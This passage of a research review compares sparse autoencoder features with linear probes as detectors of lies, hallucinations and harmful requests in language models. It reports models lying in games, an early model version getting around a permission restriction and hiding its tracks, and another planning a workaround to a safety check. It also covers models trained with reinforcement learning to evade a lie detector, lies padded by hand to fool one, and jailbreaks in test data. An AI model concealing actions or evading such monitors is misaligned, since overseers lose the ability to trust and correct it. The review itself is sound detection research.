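- quantity fields in structured data
- securities market regulation
- financial trading transactions
- trade execution code patterns

A response that makes a trade has to include an order with a quantity, and a refusal is likely to mention regulation. A feature that detects either would separate trades from refusals, even if it carried no information about the model's intentions. DeLeeuw and colleagues interpret these features as capturing "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns", but the test can't show whether the features capture those patterns or just stock-market vocabulary. Comparing illegal trades with legal ones of the same size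 and format would help distinguish the two.

These four features come from an SAE for an 8B Llama model, although the responses came from the 70B model. The researchers saw similar clusters with SAEs for both and suggest that representations of ethical decisions may be robust across model sizes. A simpler explanation is that the clusters reflect different words in the texts, which both models processed. The researchers also didn't test the features on held-out data. With 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features will differ noticeably between almost any two groups. If every feature were active often enough to test, about 650 would pass a 1% significance test by chance.

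### Text about deception and acts of deception

The texts used to label a feature automatically usually come from a large collection of web pages and books. This collection includes plenty of writing about deception, such as trial reports, spy novels and advice on spotting a cheating partner. It also contains lies, but the text usually doesn't identify them as lies. A label such as "deception and betrayal" may therefore accurately describe a feature that activates on writing about deception rather than on lies themselves.

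Convincing lies often contain words about honesty. In one of the games, Gemma 2 claimed to be a Liberal and said it was committed to transparency and to "resisting any hidden agendas". An honest Liberal could give the same speech. It is a lie only because of the role assigned much earlier in the prompt, so a feature would have to combine that role with the claim to detect it. A feature that responds to words like "fraud" need not combine the two, and it would be active on an honest news report about a fraud trial. The Among Us feature that scored 0.182 may be of this kind.

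### How well do labels predict activation?

SAE features have no known correct labels, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, and researchers usually check only about a hundred features by hand. The usual automatic test is to give a language model the label and see whether it can predict where the feature is active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version in which the model predicts activation token by token and is scored by the correlation with the real activations. In an easier version, the model only judges whether a whole text activates the feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) ran this easier kind of test on 512 features. With labels apparently written from 16 corpus texts per feature, the model recognised 71% of new texts that activated the feature.

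The label "deception" can score well on such a test whether the feature responds to lying, to crime novels or just to the word "betrayed". The negatives in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) are ten random sentences on which the feature is inactive, and random sentences seldom have anything to do with deception. Distinguishing between these three explanations requires harder negatives, such as an honest article about fraud.

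Some labels do not even identify the topic a feature responds to. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which proposes a better way to write labels, describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to demonstrate the new method, so they don't show how common such errors are. But *FADE* (2025), a study of why feature descriptions fail, also found problems with Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, and got better labels by using stronger language models to write them. Some of the inactive features in Secret Agenda may have had bad labels.

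Features are often more dependable than their labels. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, without the feature's label, and asked it for ten similar texts. On average, 92% to 94% of the new texts also activated the feature in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features, and 85% to 87% did in those with a million. Of the 1,347 features in one of the larger SAEs that had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of their new texts. Adding the auto-label to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

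These averages may not apply to a feature for lying, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often became inactive when the text was cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. For Gemma Scope, this removed between 51% and 79% of the features. A feature that depends on both the model's claim and a role assigned hundreds of tokens earlier would probably have been excluded.

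### Features that track cue words

Researchers can avoid auto-labels by choosing features whose activation differs between two sets of text, as the Among Us study did with honest and dishonest answers. But these features may respond to words that happen to be more common in one set. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), using features that appeared to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into the web text.

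Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. That range includes small effects, and each feature was classified using whichever way of inserting words worked best for it. In the 14 combinations in the main results, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect (a rise in average activation of at least 0.8 standard deviations).

For features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected and look for counterexamples. Gemini wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is demanding, because an adversary with up to ten rounds could probably find counterexamples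 for many useful detectors. It also does not rule out that many features represent reasoning together.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparsity might favour cue words. They model a reasoning activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as the word "wait", and g is random variation, with an expected squared length of 1, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. It stands for the many ways of wording the same reasoning. Even if the SAE's dictionary has exactly the right directions, the sparsity penalty λ subtracts λ/2 from the size of each coefficient and sets any that are smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is one large coefficient, so most of it survives. The rest consists of many small ones, which mostly vanish.

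Suppose a = b = 1, so the two parts start out equally large, and let λ = 0.5 and k − 1 = 100. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75. Each of the other 100 coefficients has a typical size of 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.25, and by the paper's formula at most 1.4% of their combined squared size remains on average. This is a simplified model of an already trained SAE, so it shows how the bias could arise but not how strong it is in practice.

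Lying seems likely to have the same structure, although Ma and colleagues did not test it. Models can lie with a false alibi, a denial or an invented statistic, but words like "secret" and "trust" recur across many stories about lying. The two tests could easily be adapted by inserting such words into honest answers to see whether a feature activates, and by rephrasing lies to see whether it stays active.

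Part of the weakness may come from SAEs processing one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained SAEs on longer chunks of text and tested them on passages in which the writer backtracks, with cue words such as "wait" removed. A chunk-level feature still detected 66% of the passages, compared with less than 5% for features from two token-level SAEs.

### Labelled features that were active during real concealment

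Anthropic reports a more favourable result in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety testing. In one internal coding session, an early version of the model got around a restriction on its permissions and then covered its tracks. Features related to strategic manipulation and to concealed or deceptive actions were active as it did so. In another session, a safety check blocked the model and it planned a workaround. Features related to evasion and secrecy became active, even though the text it was writing mentioned neither.

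The second session is better evidence that a labelled feature can respond to an act and not just to words describing it, because in the first session the model had called its own plan "sneaky". Even so, Anthropic interprets the features in the second session as tracking that the model was getting around a check, not that it thought this was wrong. The sessions were also selected, and they involved a much more capable model and a different SAE from those in Secret Agenda. Judging the features as detectors would also require knowing how often they are active in sessions where the model hides nothing.

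## Do sparse autoencoders detect deception better than linear probes?

In direct comparisons on lies, detectors built from SAE features have done no better than probes on raw activations, and in one case they did clearly worse. Two papers report that SAEs do better at detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that are often not lies. Neither paper reports results for the same classifier on raw activations, so the improvement may come from other parts of their methods.

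An SAE computes every feature strength from the activation h, so it can rearrange or lose the information h contains about lying, but it can't add any. The rearranged information might be easier to use, though. If a few features responded to lying and little else, a classifier could learn from fewer examples and would be less likely to fit quirks of its training data.

### Three kinds of SAE detector

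The simplest detector is a single feature with a threshold, like the honesty feature that scored 0.967 in the Among Us study. It needs almost no fitting, and people can read the texts that activate the feature. But it misses any deception that the feature doesn't respond to. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested single features on a related problem, detecting whether a question is answerable from the information given. On questions about short passages, the best single features in Gemma 2 had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe.

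Both methods gave inconsistent results on other kinds of questions. Some SAE features beat the probe on questions about celebrities, and both methods did well on equations at one layer but worse at another. For several of these datasets, the SAE also had good features that the search on the original questions had not found. Combining more features improved accuracy on the original questions but not on the new ones.

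A researcher can also train a classifier on all the features whose auto-labels mention deception. The classifier can combine several weak signals, and selecting features by label excludes those about unrelated topics. But it also excludes useful features whose labels are wrong or unexpected. This could be a serious loss, since most of the deception-labeled features in the Secret Agenda study were inactive while the model lied.

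A classifier on the whole sparse code doesn't rely on feature labels and discards the least information, but it has far more weights to fit and is harder to interpret. The Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-27B has 131,072 features, about 28 times as many as the activation has dimensions. The SAE probes of Kantamneni and colleagues are a compromise that uses at most 128 features.

### A detector from 1,598 labelled features

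Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the version that relies on labels. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each has a prompt containing several facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the prompt. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer to the company's finance chief is that nothing unusual has happened. Other models, including GPT-4o, generated the answers, so the detectors used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it processed lies it had not generated.

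Their main detector is a logistic regression on raw activations from the middle layer, at the last token. For the SAE version, they searched the auto-labels of existing SAEs for strings such as "lie" and "deceit", which gave 1,598 features. They then trained a logistic regression on each feature's maximum, minimum and mean strength over the response. The search was broad and included "trust", "evidence", "twist" and "juggle". Some of the strings are only parts of words, so "fib" may also have brought in features about fibre.

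On the same data, with 3,250 labelled examples each, a detector using raw activations had an AUROC of 0.993 and one using SAE features had an AUROC of 0.903. Cundy and Gleave thought that features already chosen for relevance might help when labels were scarce, but raw activations were still much better with only 300 examples.

This is strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence against SAEs in general. The two detectors also use different tokens, and the paper does not report results for a classifier that uses the full sparse code.

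Choosing directions by their descriptions can still help a detector transfer to new situations. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this without an SAE in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They took the 100 directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied most on role-play scenarios, and had a language model describe each one and rate how well it would generalise. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its AUROC on false reports about insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. Cundy and Gleave compared their two detectors only on DolusChat, so SAE features chosen by label might do relatively better on unfamiliar lies.

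The main ROC curve in Cundy and Gleave's paper, which plots the share of lies caught against the false positive rate, is for the raw-activation detector rather than the SAE detector. The raw-activation detector catches most lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them raises that rate above 10%. The SAE detector would presumably produce even more false positives to catch the same share. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, shows a similar tradeoff for a linear probe. The probe's AUROC for detecting falsification was 0.979, but it caught 57% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate and only 19% at 1%.

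### What happened when models trained against the detector

Cundy and Gleave mainly asked whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They tested this with the raw-activation detector. In their set-up, cheap labellers prefer lies to the truth, and expensive reviewers check only the answers the detector flags. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

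If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without adapting to the detector earns on average

−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

This is more than the reward for honesty only if t is below one third. So if a model is maximising these rewards and still lies when faced with a better detector, its lies must be ones the detector tends to miss.

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model tries several answers to each prompt. Models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. One model, also trained with GRPO but with a detector that caught 95% of lies, lied in only 8% of its answers, compared with 22% for the original Llama model.

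DPO, which learns from stored pairs of answers, kept the rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a model doesn't generate its own lies during DPO training and so can't learn which ones earn a reward. With GRPO at a detection rate of about 70%, increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model brought lying close to zero. A very weak penalty led to undetected lies about 90% of the time, often in stilted, repetitive language.

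The detector always used the original model's activations on the trained model's text, so a trained model could evade it only through its choice of words. The experiments therefore do not show that models learned to hide anything in their activations. Cundy and Gleave also evaded the detector by hand, padding a lie from the dataset with words common in truthful answers. This lowered the lie's score from above 0.9999 to 0.07.

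The choice of threshold can determine whether GRPO produces a dishonest model. A false positive rate of about 0.1% corresponded to catching 68% of lies, which is low enough that GRPO could produce one. A rate of 1% corresponded to catching 91%, which was much safer. Because the SAE detector has a lower AUROC, it would probably need many more false positives to catch 91% of lies. It might be harder to fool, but the paper does not include models trained against it.

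### Dense and sparse inputs on four kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a closer comparison by giving the same classifiers either raw ("dense") activations or the whole sparse code. Both came from layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers. The training data were 1,000 DolusChat examples covering fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The tests came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from open models:

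- In the convincing game, a model has instructions to persuade the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- In gender secret, a fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender.
- In harm-pressure choice, a model gives an answer it does not believe to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject.
- In harm-pressure knowledge, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has answered correctly elsewhere.

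Moustafa and colleagues tried seven probing methods. Besides logistic regression and difference in means, they tested a quadratic probe that adds products of pairs of inputs, and a two-direction probe that separates truth from negation. A null-space probe repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it finds. The follow-up probe uses the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled answer of "No". The upper-bound probe uses the same position but is trained on half of each test set, so it estimates how much a probe could detect with ideal training data.

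Each cell gives the AUROC for SAE features, then for dense activations.

| Probe | Convincing game | Gender secret | Harm-pressure choice | Harm-pressure knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.35 |
| Quadratic | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.54 |
| Two-direction | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.38 |
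| Difference in means | 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.37 |
| Null-space | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| Follow-up | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.43 |
| Upper-bound | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Average | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.46 |

Dense activations scored higher in 17 of the 28 comparisons and SAE features in 6, with 5 ties. Overall, dense activations averaged 0.54 and SAE features 0.53. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, and a difference this small could easily be noise.

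Much of this parity is uninformative, because two detectors that both fail also get similar scores. On harm-pressure choice, every probe trained on DolusChat scored between 0.47 and 0.53. On harm-pressure knowledge, most scored below 0.5, so the dense activations' advantage there mostly reflects SAE probes scoring slightly further below 0.5. Leaving out that dataset shrinks the gap between the averages to less than 0.01.

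The low scores on harm-pressure knowledge probably have a lot to do with wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that 125 of the 139 lies in this set for Llama-3.3-70B were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scores such denials as honest would rank most of the lies below the honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues also note that only the Llama and Mistral models have a version fine-tuned for gender secret. Gemma was apparently processing another model's lies in that test, so its activations may have contained little sign of deception.

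The upper-bound row is the most useful part of the table because its probes do detect something. They averaged 0.77 on both SAE features and activations, and the two scores differed by at most 0.03 on any dataset. With suitable training data, a classifier could recover nearly as much from the SAE features as from the activations.

Moustafa and colleagues describe harm pressure as the main exception, where SAE features improved some scores and appeared to help separate deception from signals related to safety. The AUROCs give little support for this, since two probes improved by 0.01 each on harm-pressure choice and none improved on harm-pressure knowledge. Gains in recall, the share of lies caught at a fixed threshold of 0.5, were larger. The quadratic probe's recall on harm-pressure knowledge rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it probably caught more lies only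 because it flagged more answers of every kind. Logistic regression's recall fell from 0.32 to 0.13.

### Results on hallucination that favour SAEs

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, report one of the clearest leads for SAEs. They tested Gemma-2-9B on a balanced set of 1,800 factual and hallucinated answers, and chose 100 SAE features from layers 23 to 35. For each feature, they calculated how much it favoured the wrong answer over the right one:

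Cᵢ = fᵢ dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and the model uses the two u vectors to score the wrong and correct tokens as its next output. A logistic regression on the features with the largest effects had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.844 for the best competing method, HaloScope, which uses dense hidden states. On questions from a different dataset, the regression scored 0.804 and HaloScope scored 0.789.

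Choosing the features this way helped, since 100 random features from the same layers scored only 0.76. But HaloScope was designed to learn from unlabelled text, so the comparison changes the training method as well as the features. A logistic regression on the raw activations from the same 13 layers would have been a fairer test. The paper's tables also give conflicting accuracies for the method on the original dataset, 82.8% and 85.6%.

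*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, which detects answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model has been given. RAGLens takes each feature's maximum strength over the answer and keeps the features that carry the most information about the labels. It then learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. With Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.841 on one benchmark and 0.876 on another, compared with 0.746 and 0.795 for the best competing method. Its leads were smaller with the 13B model (0.896 against 0.850, and 0.857 against 0.842).

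Curves fitted to SAE features consistently outperform many other methods, including some that use hidden states. But they also beat logistic regression on the same features, so the classifier probably accounts for part of the lead. The main comparison does not include curves fitted to raw activations.

Xiong and colleagues also found that the features worked better before the SAE's activation function than after it, so the function, which makes the code sparse, discarded useful information. With Llama-3.2-1B, using the pre-activation values raised balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78 on one dataset and from 0.56 to 0.69 on another.

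Some favourable evidence also comes from Whisper, a speech-recognition model that can transcribe words nobody said. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), SAE features preserved the signal in the raw activations and sometimes made the classes easier to separate, and only 50 to 100 features were needed. Small subsets can also work without an SAE, so the SAE may not have concentrated the signal. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, 500 randomly chosen neurons did at least as well as the full layer in every model.

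### What near-parity shows

The upper-bound results suggest that the SAE keeps most of the information about lies that a probe can find in the activations, but there is no sign in the rest of the comparison that it makes this information easier to separate. This may be because a linear probe can already use nearly all of the available signal, if lies are like hallucinations in this respect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

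A classifier on 131,072 SAE features can nearly match one on raw activations even if no single feature represents deception, because it can combine many small clues about topic, tone and wording. This may explain why the full set of features roughly matched raw activations while the features that Cundy and Gleave chose by keyword did not. The comparison is only suggestive because the models, SAEs and tests were different, but it fits the AxBench result that features are much worse detectors when they are chosen by their auto-labels.

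## How do the two compare on other safety-relevant classification tasks?

Linear probes have also beaten SAE features in most tests on harmful requests and ordinary text classification. SAE features did better when the evidence was scattered through a passage and labels were plentiful, and sometimes when there were no labelled examples of harm. These tests are mostly larger than tests of lie detection, because people can usually label a dangerous request from its text without knowing what the model represents as true.

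### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful user requests, a practical task that simpler methods could also attempt. They expected SAE features to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should fit fewer quirks of its training data.

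The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources and included harmless prompts that sound toxic.

Some of the harmful prompts had jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most of these asked the model to play a role, and one was an optimised string of characters. Four jailbreaks appeared in training and two different ones in the out-of-distribution set. The researchers also put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words (in training) or repeating it in capitals (in the out-of-distribution set). A detector that only responds to dangerous words would flag these harmless tasks too.

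The results were:

- A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution.
- No single SAE feature could fit even the training set well.
- A classifier on about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set.
- Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. The best single feature then came close to it in some cases.
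- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than the dense probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower out of distribution. With a fine-tuned SAE, the out-of-distribution loss was 0.039.

The SAE classifiers lost most on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The dense probe had some help from an SAE, because the team had used SAE features to find formatting differences between the two training collections and had removed those differences before the comparison. After this and other negative results, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

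### How far to trust the dense probe

DeepMind's AUROC of 0.999 comes from one set of prompts, and probes for harmful intent may do worse on others. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested similar probes in four model families. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a classifier that used only the words. On an independent set, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also failed to transfer to another, a problem that DeepMind's score would not show because AUROC doesn't measure whether a threshold is well placed.

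*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared linear probes with fine-tuned language models at detecting harmful conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When every detector was set to block only 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probes were about as robust to a fixed set of jailbreaks as the fine-tuned models. By the paper's estimate, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. SAE classifiers therefore have to compete with probes that already perform well and need very little compute.

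### 113 datasets and the "quiver of arrows"

Any one task could be a bad fit for SAEs, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Few of the datasets concern safety. The tasks include judging whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and partly replicated them on Llama-3.1-8B.

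Testing many SAE probes against a baseline can produce false wins if researchers report only the best test score. Suppose a baseline and ten SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance moves each test score independently by about 0.02. The best of the ten SAE probes will then score about 0.83 on average, so reporting only that probe would make SAEs appear to beat the baseline by 0.03. Kantamneni and colleagues initially saw wins of this kind on some very noisy datasets, but the wins became unreliable once they stopped choosing methods by test score.

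Their solution, which they call the "quiver of arrows", chooses among methods the way a practitioner could. The quiver starts with five methods on raw activations: logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a small neural network, boosted decision trees, and regression on the directions of greatest variation. For each dataset, the researchers pick the method with the best AUROC on validation data and record its AUROC on separate test data. They then add SAE probes to the quiver and repeat the procedure. A method may still win on the validation data by luck, but that luck doesn't inflate its test AUROC.

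The test favors SAEs in one respect, because an SAE probe that is usually worse can still improve the average if it is much better on a few datasets and the validation scores identify them. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, however, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, where a dense probe has trouble finding the right direction. They tried four:

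- *Scarce data*, with as few as two training examples.
- *Unbalanced classes*, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- *Wrong labels*, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- *Changed inputs*, with eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance through translation or altered names.

In some settings with scarce or unbalanced data, the quiver selected SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, but average performance did not improve in any setting. Validation scores are a poor guide to test scores when labels are wrong or inputs have changed, so for those cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse with changed inputs.

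One of the changed datasets used French translations of English text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in the English text with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on the translations because it detected the English words more than the idea of a living room, and was not active on the French phrase at all.

The SAE's design didn't matter much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes did slightly better on features from the newer designs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

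### Combining evidence from many tokens

Most of the probes in the 113-dataset study read only the last token. A harmful request may have its clearest evidence much earlier, and SAE features offer a simple way to collect it. *Max-pooling* takes each feature's greatest strength anywhere in the text:

Fᵢ = max(fᵢ at token 1, fᵢ at token 2, …, fᵢ at token T)

If feature i responds to pathogens, Fᵢ is large when the text mentions one anywhere. The same operation makes little sense on raw activations, because a single entry of h rarely has a clear meaning, and a large negative value may matter as much as a large positive one.

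The best-known early result in favour of SAEs relied on max-pooling. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text. With max-pooling, SAE features did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on other synthetic prompts. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people.

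Features had their largest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The AUROC was 0.96 with features and 0.90 with raw activations. This is a success on unfamiliar data, but it comes from one topic, and Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. Both classifiers had also learned a formatting quirk associated with harmless prompts in the synthetic data.

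The comparison also depends on giving raw activations an equally good way to combine tokens. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations entry by entry. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly and tried a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + … + a_T(v·h_T)

Here h₁ is the activation at token 1, and v is the direction that signals the concept. The weights a₁ to a_T add up to 1, and each is proportional to e^(q·h) at its token, where q is a second learned direction that picks out the informative tokens.

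On 60 of the datasets, max-pooling across tokens raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6% when the baselines could use only the last token. When the baselines could also combine tokens using learned weights, the SAE probes won on 8.7%. More than half of their apparent advantage came from giving only the SAE probes access to the whole text.

### When SAEs won at OpenAI

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports more favourable results. The two OpenAI researchers used activations from a version of GPT-4o for four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and telling positive from negative film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 features, with 64 active on each token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens and then on 7.7 billion more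 from chats.

They compared three kinds of probe. The simplest reads the raw activation at the last token. The SAE version max-pools the features and runs logistic regression on the 1,000 that differ most between the classes. In *prompted probing*, they add a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and probe the activation just before the model answers. The question can lead the model to combine the relevant information in one place, but this method requires running the model again on the reformatted passage.

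With few labelled examples, prompted probing was generally the best of the three. The SAE probe caught up as the number of examples grew, and it usually beat the simple probe. Film reviews were an exception, where max-pooling did worse than using the last token when labels were scarce, probably because a model combines information about a review's sentiment at the end and the other tokens add mostly noise.

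The best choice therefore depends on what is available. Tillman and Mossing's recommendations amount to the following.

| Extra run of the model for each text? | Other resources | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few or no labels | Ask the model directly, or use a prompted probe |
| Yes | Many labels | Prompted probe |
| No | Many labels and the means to train an SAE | Max-pooled SAE probe |
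| No | No means to train an SAE | Simple probe on raw activations |

The SAE's ranking in the table might not hold against a stronger baseline. Tillman and Mossing tried max-pooling and averaging raw activations, and neither worked well, but they did not test a probe with learned token weights. On the 113 datasets, that kind of probe removed much of the SAE's advantage, and it needs no SAE training.

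SAE probes were also less reliable on unfamiliar text. Tillman and Mossing trained probes to detect harassment and violence in English passages and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. When performance on familiar text was equal, SAE probes transferred worse than the simple probe in two of these four comparisons. Prompted probes matched or beat the simple probe in all four.

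The poor transfer was from English to other languages, which agrees with the "living room" result and conflicts with Anthropic's. Anthropic's SAE was trained on a lot of biology text, which may have given it features for pathogens that work across languages. The three studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

### How an SAE can lose what a probe needs

An SAE splits each activation into a reconstruction ĥ and a leftover error, so a probe's dot product with the activation splits in the same way:

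w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

A probe on the SAE's reconstruction cannot use information left in the reconstruction error. Training makes this error small overall, but does not guarantee that the reconstruction preserves any particular concept. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, an SAE can explain 95% of the variance and still lose that difference completely.

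The DeepMind team measured this loss directly with a probe on the reconstruction. The probe could use all the features at once, so its lower score wasn't caused by using too few. The loss was tiny on familiar prompts, possibly because other cues that survived reconstruction were enough there. Those cues may have stopped working when the prompts changed.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also found useful information in the SAE's reconstruction error. When they gave their classifier both the features and the prediction of a second classifier trained on the error, it did as well as a classifier trained on raw activations. The error alone did about as well as the features alone. The sparsity penalty shrinks feature strengths, which may leave part of each feature's contribution in the error, so this result does not mean the SAE missed everything important.

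An SAE can also lose information through *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose the direction g stands for harmful requests in general and s for weapons, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. A request about weapons has the activation h = g + s. The SAE can represent h with two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with one merged feature in the direction (g + s)/√2, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct h equally well, but the merged feature has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The general feature then stays inactive on requests about weapons, although its label still describes harmful requests.

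A classifier can compensate by including the merged feature, but only if the training data contain requests about weapons. A new type of harm with its own merged feature would go undetected, whereas a dense probe along g would still respond. Smith and colleagues mention absorption as a known flaw of SAEs but did not test whether it caused the failures in their experiment.

The concept may also be spread over many features. A dense probe can add up hundreds of weak signals, while a classifier on 20 features leaves out most of them. On the 113 datasets, SAE probes did better with more features, and with SAEs that kept more features active per token. This fits the experiments on lies, in which classifiers on the whole sparse code did nearly as well as classifiers on raw activations. "Harmful intent" may be especially hard to capture with a few features, because what counts as harmful depends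 partly on the judgement of whoever labelled the data.

The set of active features can change even when the request stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) rewrote 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, changing the format around the request, or making small edits to words and punctuation. In all 27 SAEs they tested, across eight language models, the added context and formatting changed the active features more than the small edits did.

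Mei and Ma then trained linear classifiers on SAE features to detect unsafe prompts, using Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each rewritten prompt, they found up to 20 features that had changed strongly and consistently in other versions of the same prompt. These features accounted for 43% of the total change in feature contributions to the classifier's score in Gemma and 56% in Llama. Jailbreaks also put new text around a request, so such changes may be one reason SAE classifiers transfer poorly to new jailbreaks. But Mei and Ma did not compare these classifiers with probes on raw activations, whose scores may shift as much.

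### Do these tests count against SAEs?

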